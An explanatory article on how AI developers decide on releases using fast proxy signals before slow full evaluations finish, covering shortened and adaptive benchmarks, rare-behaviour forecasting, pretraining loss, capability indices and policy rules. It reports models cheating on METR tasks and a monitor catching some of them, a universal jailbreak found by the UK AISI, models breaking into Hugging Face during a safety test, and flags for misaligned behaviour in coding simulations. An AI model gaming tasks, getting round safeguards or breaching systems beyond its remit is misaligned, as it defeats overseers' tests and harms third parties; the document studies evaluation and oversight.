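# Deciding on AI releases with fast proxy signals before full evaluations finish

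## Why release decisions come before the full results

Developers normally test what a new artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and how it behaves before giving people access to it. The quickest tests finish within hours, but the slowest, which depend on specialists, outside organisations or laboratory work, can take weeks or months. Developers often cannot wait that long to decide on access, so they use *proxy signals*, which are faster or cheaper measurements used to predict the result of the full set of tests. A *provisional gate* is a rule for deciding from these signals whether to release, restrict or hold a system until the full results arrive.

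Suppose a company has a new checkpoint, a version of a model saved during or after training, and its engineers want to start writing code with it today. The automated tests finish this evening, but the biologists and security specialists won't finish their evaluations until next week. If the company lets the engineers start tomorrow, it must decide using only the automated test results. If it waits for the specialists, the engineers work with the older model for another week, and by then training may have produced a newer checkpoint that nobody has tested.

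### What a full evaluation contains

A *full evaluation* is the complete set of tests an organisation would want before deciding whether to release a model, including the slow ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, divides the work into automated tests and "deep dives" by experts and outside bodies. Anthropic draws on similar evidence from automated evaluations, third-party assessments, red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help or behaviour out of a model) and uplift trials (which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help).

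Automated question sets are fast because software administers and grades them. Agent tasks, in which a model works through a project using tools, take longer, partly because people have to check some of the results. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an account of its work on OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It ran the model on 170 tasks, estimated how long a skilled person needs for each, and calculated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A monitoring program then flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating. Reviewers read those runs and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, so a decision made before the review would have relied on a figure almost 40% too high. METR also gave the model two projects that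 would each take a programmer more than 20 hours, and scored those by hand.

METR's evaluation took two weeks, and the model changed during that time. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11 it learned that the second checkpoint was the final version. A day later it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14.

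Expert red-teaming can produce a result quickly, but checking the fix takes another round of testing. Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which is a general method of getting round the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Laboratory studies also take time because they involve recruitment and bench work, which more computing power does not speed up.

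Outside testers get anywhere from no access before release to more than 20 business days, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did much of the research for that list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the individual entries need some caution.

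| Model | Tester | Time available | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

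Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also had access to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It gave no formal assessment, because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Some testing windows are longer. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which relies heavily on companies' own survey answers, gives the longest continuous access as two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok 4. Still, testers report that their time has shrunk. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of the later model o3 had only days. Some had longer than others, as miclchen lists 15 days for METR's work on o3 and a smaller related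 model. OpenAI attributed part of the reduction to automation. More than a year later, in July 2026, some testers told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they had days where they used to have weeks, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they shared with other testers.

The most thorough outside assessments take months. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's part will take six people four months inside the company. These assessments cover training and internal use in general, and a developer could hardly repeat them for every checkpoint.

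### Why the decision cannot always wait

Models now change faster than people can examine them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) explains that the company was expanding its automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that updates a model every month and evaluates each version for twenty business days, or four weeks, would finish each evaluation about when the next version arrived. Charnock and colleagues add that the results of a long test may not apply to the released model if it differs too much from the one the testers received.

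Staff also begin using a model well before the public does. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review, and published its evaluation report in April. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI deployed GPT-5 broadly to its own staff before outside testers had finished. xAI reported that outside testers of Grok 4 finished before the company deployed the model broadly to its staff.

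Competition shortens the time further. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Companies that build on other companies' models face the same pressure. GitLab, which sells software for programmers, aims to validate a model from an existing supplier in five business days and one from a new supplier in 15. It also has a five-day fast path for open-source models, for use when a new model offers a significant competitive advantage or a critical deadline is near. GitLab is checking quality, cost and legal terms, so a mistake there would do far less harm than releasing a model that can help build a weapon.

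Delaying a release also keeps useful abilities from users. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and the people who repair such flaws want that ability early. Even after a longer wait, some uncertainty remains. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. OpenAI regards any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

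### The available actions

In ordinary software work, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) defines a gate as a rule that sends each change to one of three outcomes: ship it, kill it, or run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Developers of powerful models have a wider choice:

- **Release** the system to everyone for whom the developer built it.
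- **Release to a few.** Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work.
- **Restrict functions.** The Next Web (2026) reported that the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses to write working demonstrations of an attack, and that business customers get no access until an administrator switches it on.
- **Hold** the system back.
- **Order more tests**, usually combined with a hold or a restriction. The committee that advises OpenAI's leadership on severe risks can ask for deep dives when it needs more evidence.

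Holding a release carries its own risk because it leaves the previous model in use, and that model may be worse in some respects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Holding Astra would have kept users on the model with more flags. But Astra also has stronger hacking abilities, and its written reasoning is harder to monitor, so the figure does not show which choice was safer.

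More testing also costs money. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder security test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

### False passes and false holds

A gate can fail by letting through a system that the full evaluation would have restricted (a *false pass*), or by holding back or restricting one that the full evaluation would have cleared (a *false hold*).

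| | Full evaluation finds it dangerous | Full evaluation finds it safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal flags it, gate holds or restricts** | Correct hold | False hold |
| **Signal does not flag it, gate releases** | False pass | Correct pass |

*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous systems that a signal flags (the left-hand column). *Specificity* is the share of safe systems that it leaves unflagged (the right-hand column). The *base rate* is the share of systems reaching the gate that are dangerous. Treating the full evaluation as the truth, as the table does, is a simplification, because full evaluations also miss dangerous abilities and sometimes overstate them. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time and deeper access would reduce both errors.

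METR's monitoring program for detecting cheating shows how sensitivity, specificity and base rate interact, although it sorted runs of a single model rather than whole systems. Its sensitivity was 95% on earlier examples of known cheating. In the new evaluation it flagged 27 of 385 runs, and 13 of the 27 turned out to be honest. If it missed hardly any cheating, there were about 371 honest runs and it did not flag 358 of them, a specificity of about 96.5%. Both figures are high, yet nearly half the flags were wrong because the base rate was under 4%. If half the runs had been cheating, the same program would have flagged about 183 real cases and 7 honest runs, and missed around ten cases, compared with at most one here. A developer therefore cannot tell from a signal's accuracy alone how many of its passes or holds are mistakes.

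Wrongly flagging a run is also an easier error to notice than missing a run that cheated. Someone found a wrongly flagged run by reading it, but a cheating run that the program missed would have stayed in the score.

### Internal use, public release and published weights

*Internal deployment* means that the developer's own staff and systems use a model. *External deployment* gives access to customers, partners or the public, which can include many people the developer doesn't know, some of whom may want to misuse the model. Internal deployment involves fewer people, but the model may work inside the company's own infrastructure, with access that no customer has. Before its staff used Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed the model to guard against damage it could do with that access.

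Many outside tests have come too late to inform the decision to start using a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release, although some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use. Apollo sells such evaluations and has an interest in earlier access, but the Hugging Face break-in supports its argument. Companies may also put safeguards in place later for internal use than for public use. Researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases developers had not put internal safeguards in place. By September 2026, OpenAI was requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model stays within its instructions and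 limits, before internal use.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a law requiring developers to file a fingerprint of each checkpoint in a covered model family with an auditor and to use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period. The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because banning it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for instance when a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly trained one could counter it.

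Release decisions also differ in whether the developer can reverse them. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its refusals, remove a function or close access once the slow results arrive. This limits the harm from a false pass to what happened in the meantime, which may still be serious because nobody can undo a successful attack or take back instructions that a user has copied. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot recall them, and anyone can keep a copy, alter it and train away its refusals. OpenAI's framework therefore lists releasing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new assessment, and calls for tests in which evaluators retrain the model as an attacker might.

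## Fast tests and indicators that stand in for slow evaluations

The closest substitute for a slow test is a smaller version of the same test. Other signals are available earlier, some before training finishes, but they usually reveal less about any particular danger.

### Shortened benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a popular one, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Running HELM, a broader collection, took more than 4,000 hours of processor time per model, or over $10,000 in fees. Much of this work is redundant, because a model that gets one question right tends to get certain others right too. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU to 100 questions and still estimated a model's full score to within about 2 percentage points on average.

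Their method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed for standardised tests of people. The theory treats each answer as a matter of the test-taker's ability and the question's properties. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b sets how hard the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Take an easy question with a = 1 and b = −1, and a hard one with a = 1 and b = 3. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering the easy question correctly and a 12% chance on the hard one.

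To use the formula, Maia Polo and colleagues first collected the answers of about 300 models that had taken the whole test, and worked out a and b for every question. They then ran a new model on 100 questions and found the value of θ that made its pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. The formula then gives the model's chance of answering each of the roughly 13,900 remaining questions correctly. Adding those chances to its actual results gives an estimate of the full score. The working version uses between 2 and 15 separate abilities for each model, since a model can be good at law and poor at mathematics.

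The choice of the 100 questions also matters. The researchers sorted all the questions into 100 groups, so that the questions in each group called for similar abilities at a similar level, and took the question nearest the centre of each group. They weighted each answer by the size of its group, then combined the weighted average with the formula's prediction to get the final estimate.

The method stayed accurate when the researchers fitted it on older models and tested it on the most recent ones. In a separate trial with 99 randomly chosen models, the error stayed within 4 points for all but one very weak model. An error of that size matters only near the threshold for a decision. If a developer restricts models that score above 60%, it could change the decision for a model estimated at 59%, but not for one estimated at 45%. Maia Polo and colleagues expected larger errors for models that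 fail simple questions while answering hard ones, and after rapid gains in ability. They advised refitting the method regularly with results from newer models.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao later improved the prediction step in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026). They chose questions that each predict the total score well but overlap little with one another. They then fitted a regression that can also learn from combinations of questions, for example when getting two particular questions right means more than the two results do separately. With results from 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, their method had smaller errors than tinyBenchmarks and ranked models more accurately.

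It did worse when it had very few earlier models to learn from. The simplest alternative is to average the model's score on randomly chosen questions. This doesn't rely on patterns learned from older models, so it still works on a new kind of model. But it is imprecise. For a model that gets half the questions right, 100 random questions give a standard error of 5 points, and halving that error takes 400. The learned methods are more precise, but a model being considered for release is often stronger than the ones they learned from, so the 2-point figure may be optimistic for such a model.

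### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. If p is the chance that the model answers correctly, the information in the answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A question the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of getting right. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) notes that questions that sharply separate stronger models from weaker ones help most when their difficulty is close to the model's ability.

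*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites earlier work that needed up to 90% fewer questions. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends the approach from right-or-wrong answers to scores on a continuous scale. Its method gives most of the questions to models that are hard to tell apart. Ending the test once the ranking was clear took 32% fewer questions and cost 39% less than an adaptive test of fixed length.

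These methods need a bank of questions whose difficulty has already been estimated from other models' answers. *Knowing When to Stop* points out that a new benchmark may have no such bank, and that some safety tests need to cover every task. For example, a developer that has just written a test of whether a model helps with a new kind of weapon has no answers from other models to calibrate it with. The paper's method avoids the problem by checking during the run whether the results so far are enough to support a conclusion.

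A developer can also skip whole benchmarks and predict their scores from the ones it has run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this with a table of scores for 84 models. Its predictions were better when the table included models released around the same time as the new one, and when at least one earlier model had a similar pattern of scores. They were also better for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Scores are therefore harder to predict for a model unlike those in the table, which is also the kind of model whose abilities the developer knows least about.

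### Shortened agent tests

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than question sets, but each task costs much more to run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost per run of $163 for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and about $800 for a whole set of agent benchmarks. With expensive models, a single run of one benchmark can cost more than $2,800.

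Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, because these carry the most information. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and saved a median of $447 per agent across the benchmarks that had enough tasks in that range. The method requires five to ten agents to take the full test first, and about 15 for stable results. It failed on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, because only about four of its 65 tasks fell in the range.

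The shortened tests were much better at ranking agents than at predicting their scores. An agent's result depends partly on its *scaffold*, the software around the model that controls its tools, memory and retries. When Ndzomga predicted results for scaffolds that were new to the method, it still put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Score predictions explained 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest trial and 65% on new scaffolds. On one web-browsing benchmark, the predictions were worse than giving every agent the average score. These figures also come from the selection method that worked best on each benchmark, and a first-time user wouldn't know which one that was.

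A short test that only ranks agents correctly is enough for a leaderboard, but a gate usually compares a score with a fixed limit, so the score itself has to be right. Suppose two agents would score 40% and 50% on the full test, but the short test predicts 55% and 65%. The order is correct, but a gate with an upper limit of 60% would wrongly hold the second agent. Ndzomga therefore advises against using the method for claims about absolute ability, and recommends running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability.

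The filter also removes the tasks that almost every earlier agent failed. This helps with ranking, since a test of only the hardest tasks ranked agents badly. But it may be a serious loss for a safety decision, because a dangerous new ability could first appear on those tasks.

Adding tasks doesn't always help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) drew random subsets of tasks 500 times at each size and compared the resulting rankings. Each extra task improved the ranking by less than the one before, and some benchmarks separated models far better than others.

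### Forecasting rare behaviour

A harmful behaviour can be too rare to appear in a test and still occur often once millions of people use the model. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding nothing. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would produce about 100 cases daily.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues use a small test to estimate risk at a larger scale. They estimate the chance that each request would produce a given behaviour, even when that chance is tiny, instead of recording only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text, so they can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. For behaviours with no fixed wording, they sample many answers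 to the same request.

They then look only at the riskiest requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima such as floods, predicts how the highest value in a sample grows with sample size. If p is the probability that a request produces the behaviour, −ln(−ln p) for the riskiest request rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of requests.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The transformed values are about −2.63 and −2.22, a rise of 0.41. Adding 0.41 for each further tenfold increase in requests gives a chance of about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 and about 1 in 15 for the riskiest of a million. The forecast would then include a request that succeeds quite often, even though it was based on a test that produced no harmful answers.

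Jones, Tong and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts to gain power, at up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The forecasts depend on later requests resembling the test requests. People looking for a jailbreak don't send typical requests, and they learn from one another's successes, so the method is better suited to ordinary use than to determined attacks.

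### Tests built from real use

A developer can make test requests more realistic by taking them from work that people gave an earlier model. The developer then runs the new model on the same tasks and counts the problems. This count stands in for the model's behaviour after release, which nobody can measure in advance.

OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks has a similar purpose. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of that size can detect fairly rare problems. If a behaviour never occurs in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate is probably below about 1 in 18,000.

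But a large sample doesn't make the simulation accurate. In real use, a person reacts to what the new model does, and the model's actions change the files and systems it works with, so the interaction can become unlike anything in the old record. To check the prediction, a developer would have to count the same kind of flags on similar tasks after release and compare the rates. If both models' rates were higher than in the simulation but Astra's was still half of Sol's, the test would have been good for choosing between the models but poor for judging whether either was safe enough.

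### Training compute and pretraining loss

General indicators measure a model's overall capability without testing for a particular danger. The earliest is training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which a developer can estimate before training starts. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for companies that trail the leading developers, combines compute with quick tests. A company following it fits scaling laws, curves relating compute to test scores, and forecasts how much compute would take a model past a limit.

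One suggested test for chemical and biological weapons consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. It replaces uplift trials, in which non-experts attempt harmless but relevant tasks. Human experts scored 79% on these questions, and OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 73.1%. A model that scores below the limit on every such test, and has no special training on chemical or biological data, avoids the more intensive evaluations. METR leaves the limits blank for each company to fill in, but wants them well below expert performance because it considers such benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities.

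Compute is a weaker guide when developers learn to get more ability from the same amount. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity when OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a different measure.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p on text the model did not train on, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A developer can calculate the loss for any checkpoint during pretraining by running the model over the text once, with no answers to grade.

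In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes log-perplexity as an industry-wide measure of progress. Exame (2026) dates the proposal to November 22, 2026. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, while GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to the new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. A score of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

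Pachocki expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet. He wants companies to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they can understand and monitor their models better. Developers could therefore use loss to decide when to hold a model or order more tests, but not to choose which tests to run.

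Perplexity's biggest known flaw as a proxy is that it misses improvements made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A release gate based only on pretraining loss would have treated GPT-5.2 much like GPT-4. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

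OpenAI linked particular scores to particular abilities afterwards, so the link is also weak evidence that scores can predict abilities. Pachocki himself says it wasn't clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. thezvi adds that nearly everything about models has improved over time, so a falling loss and better mathematics would go together even if one did not cause the other. He still considers the measure useful for tracking one family of models.

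Scores are harder to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, but could compare it directly with the scores of OpenAI's models only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers raised another objection, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

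Even within one company, equal drops in loss need not mean equal gains in capability. Loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller drops in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a limit set by extrapolating from past progress could be too loose.

### Capability indices and staff surveys

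A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number, so it includes gains from later training that loss leaves out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview uses such an index to help judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for this capability at roughly two years of progress in one year, and counts only the acceleration that AI causes.

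The company had previously relied on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model could not be close to the threshold if it failed them. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat the best human performance on all of these tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule out that a model was close to the threshold.

Anthropic's index adapts one from the research organisation Epoch AI and again uses item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plotted the scores of its leading models against time and fitted one straight line up to a chosen date and another after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the date and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.

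For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break. A ratio of 2 would mean the pace had doubled, so the choice of break could change whether the result reached that threshold. The score for Mythos Preview was also uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure the model well, and a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

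Anthropic uses the index mainly to rule out the danger, since AI cannot have sped up progress if overall progress has not sped up. Here progress had sped up, so the company needed other evidence to explain why. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them much. Anthropic regards this as its most direct evidence but admits that it is the hardest to support publicly, because the details are sensitive.

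The index is also a late signal for this threshold, although it is fast to compute. The slope up to Mythos Preview can include help from earlier models, but not what Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. By the time the index shows a model's effect on research, the developer has been using that model for some time.

Staff surveys are a more direct way to assess the current model. Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos Preview's strengths and weaknesses. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the participants, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who think the model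 could already replace such a worker could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 27%.

In a survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. The survey alone was not enough to determine whether the model was above or below the threshold, because that also depended on Anthropic's estimate of how much extra research effort speeds up progress.

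Anthropic gave most weight to the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. The officer drew on staff experience and concluded that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion on this threshold than it had been for any earlier model.

### The signals compared

| Signal | Delay | Cost | What it stands in for | Known error |
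|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened question set | Time to answer about 100 questions | Under 1% of the questions in MMLU | Score on the full benchmark | About 2 points on average; possibly more for much stronger models |
| Adaptive test | Varies; can end once the result is clear | Up to 90% fewer questions | Score or rank on the full benchmark | Most versions need earlier results to set question difficulty |
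| Shortened agent test | Time to run 30% to 56% of the tasks | Median saving of $447 per agent over six benchmarks | Rank on the full benchmark | About 10% of pairs in the wrong order on new scaffolds; scores much less reliable |
| Forecast of rare behaviour | Time for a small test and a calculation | Up to 1,000 times fewer requests | Failures at deployment scale | Unreliable if later requests differ from the test |
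| Simulation of real tasks | One run through the tasks | More than 54,000 tasks at OpenAI | Behaviour after release | Depends on how closely the simulation matches later use |
| Training compute | Available before training | Almost none | General ability | Misses gains in efficiency |
| Pretraining loss | Available during pretraining | One pass over a held-out text | General ability | Showed little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 |
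| Slope of a capability index | Once benchmark results are in | Little beyond the benchmarks themselves | Acceleration of AI research | Ratio from 1.86 to 4.3 for one model; looks backward |
| Staff survey | Up to six weeks of staff use for Mythos Preview | Time of 18 people | Ability to replace junior researchers | Small sample; answers can change after discussion |

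## Using results from earlier checkpoints and earlier models

A developer can also base its decision on a *lagged result*, which is a completed full evaluation of an earlier system. This avoids the gaps of a shortened test because the specialists did all their work, but they tested a different system from the one the developer now wants to release.

### How the tested system can differ

The closest match to the release model is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, though training after the test may have added abilities or changed what the model refuses to do. Developers sometimes test a different version deliberately. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran some of its tests for catastrophic risks on a "helpful only" version without safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about weapons may still be able to answer it, and an attacker might get past the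 refusal.

A predecessor model differs from the new model in more ways than an earlier checkpoint does, including its size, training data and training methods. The developer usually expects the new model to be stronger.

A result can also go out of date when the model stays the same. OpenAI counts customer fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own data) and significant new features among the changes that can make an existing assessment "no longer reasonably applicable". For example, a model that gains a web browser and a way to run code can carry out steps it could previously only describe.

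For dangerous abilities, a finding that an earlier model had the ability is more likely to hold for its successor than a finding that it did not. If last year's model could help a novice build a weapon, a stronger successor very probably can too, and the developer can restrict it without waiting for new tests. But a successor may have gained an ability that last year's model lacked, so the errors from relying on older results are mostly false passes. Behaviour and safeguards are less predictable, because later training can repair a fault or introduce one.

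### When an old result stops counting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had an explicit rule for this. Staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. It was if either of these had happened:

- Automated tests in risky subjects showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
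- Six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated.

Below both limits, "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order it.

*Effective compute* combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. A K-fold increase means that performance improved as much as if the developer had multiplied the original model's training compute by K. For example, if a company doubles its training compute but a better training method gives it the benefit of four times as much, effective compute has increased fourfold.

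Each new model was compared with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment, which was not necessarily the last release. This stopped small increases from adding up unnoticed. Suppose a company releases three models in a row, each with 1.6 times the effective compute of the one before. They have 1.6, 2.6 and 4.1 times the effective compute of the last comprehensively assessed model, so the third requires new tests.

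Anthropic used calendar time for the second limit because it had no good measure of how much better prompting, tools and fine-tuning improve a model. Time is a crude substitute, since a month with a major advance counts the same as a month without one. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the limit from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it finished its latest evaluations three days late under the old rule, and says the delay improved their quality. METR's template for companies behind the leading developers has the same two limits, a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months, once a company's models pass the early limits.

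Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced this system on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers and safeguards of all the company's public models and some internal ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps that schedule and states that the reports "will not be published with each new model release".

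Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must still publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose main risks it has already analysed in public. For a model that only its staff use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. The next Risk Report must then review the decision to use that model internally and discuss whether it still looks reasonable given anything learned since.

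The old rule set out when Anthropic had to test again, whereas the new one sets out when it has to publish an analysis. The new rule also has no numerical threshold like the fourfold limit, so more depends on how the company interprets "significantly". This was easy to judge for Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered it significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest Risk Report, and published an update. After new tests, it concluded that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at tasks related to known chemical and biological weapons, but that its risk profile was "effectively similar".

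A smaller improvement might not lead to an update. A Risk Report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may be six months away. If no model in between qualifies for a separate analysis, the latest public assessment can be about seven months old.

### Modified and similar models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models made from another model by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), fine-tuning (training a model further on new data) or quantisation (storing a model's weights less precisely so that it takes less computation to run). If OpenAI has determined that the original model does not reach its High capability threshold, these versions "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

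This is a reasonable assumption for quantised models and most distilled ones, which are usually somewhat weaker than the original. Fine-tuning is riskier because its purpose is often to make a model better at something. The rule also applies equally to originals just below the threshold and those far below it. If the original reached 95% of the dangerous level, a 10% improvement from fine-tuning would take the new version past it. OpenAI would need at least a quick test to notice, and the rule doesn't define what would justify running one.

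The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, companies run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at appropriate trigger points during development and complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the Code, has the company define these trigger points in advance. For example, the company might run automated tests each time training compute doubles and again before staff get access to the model.

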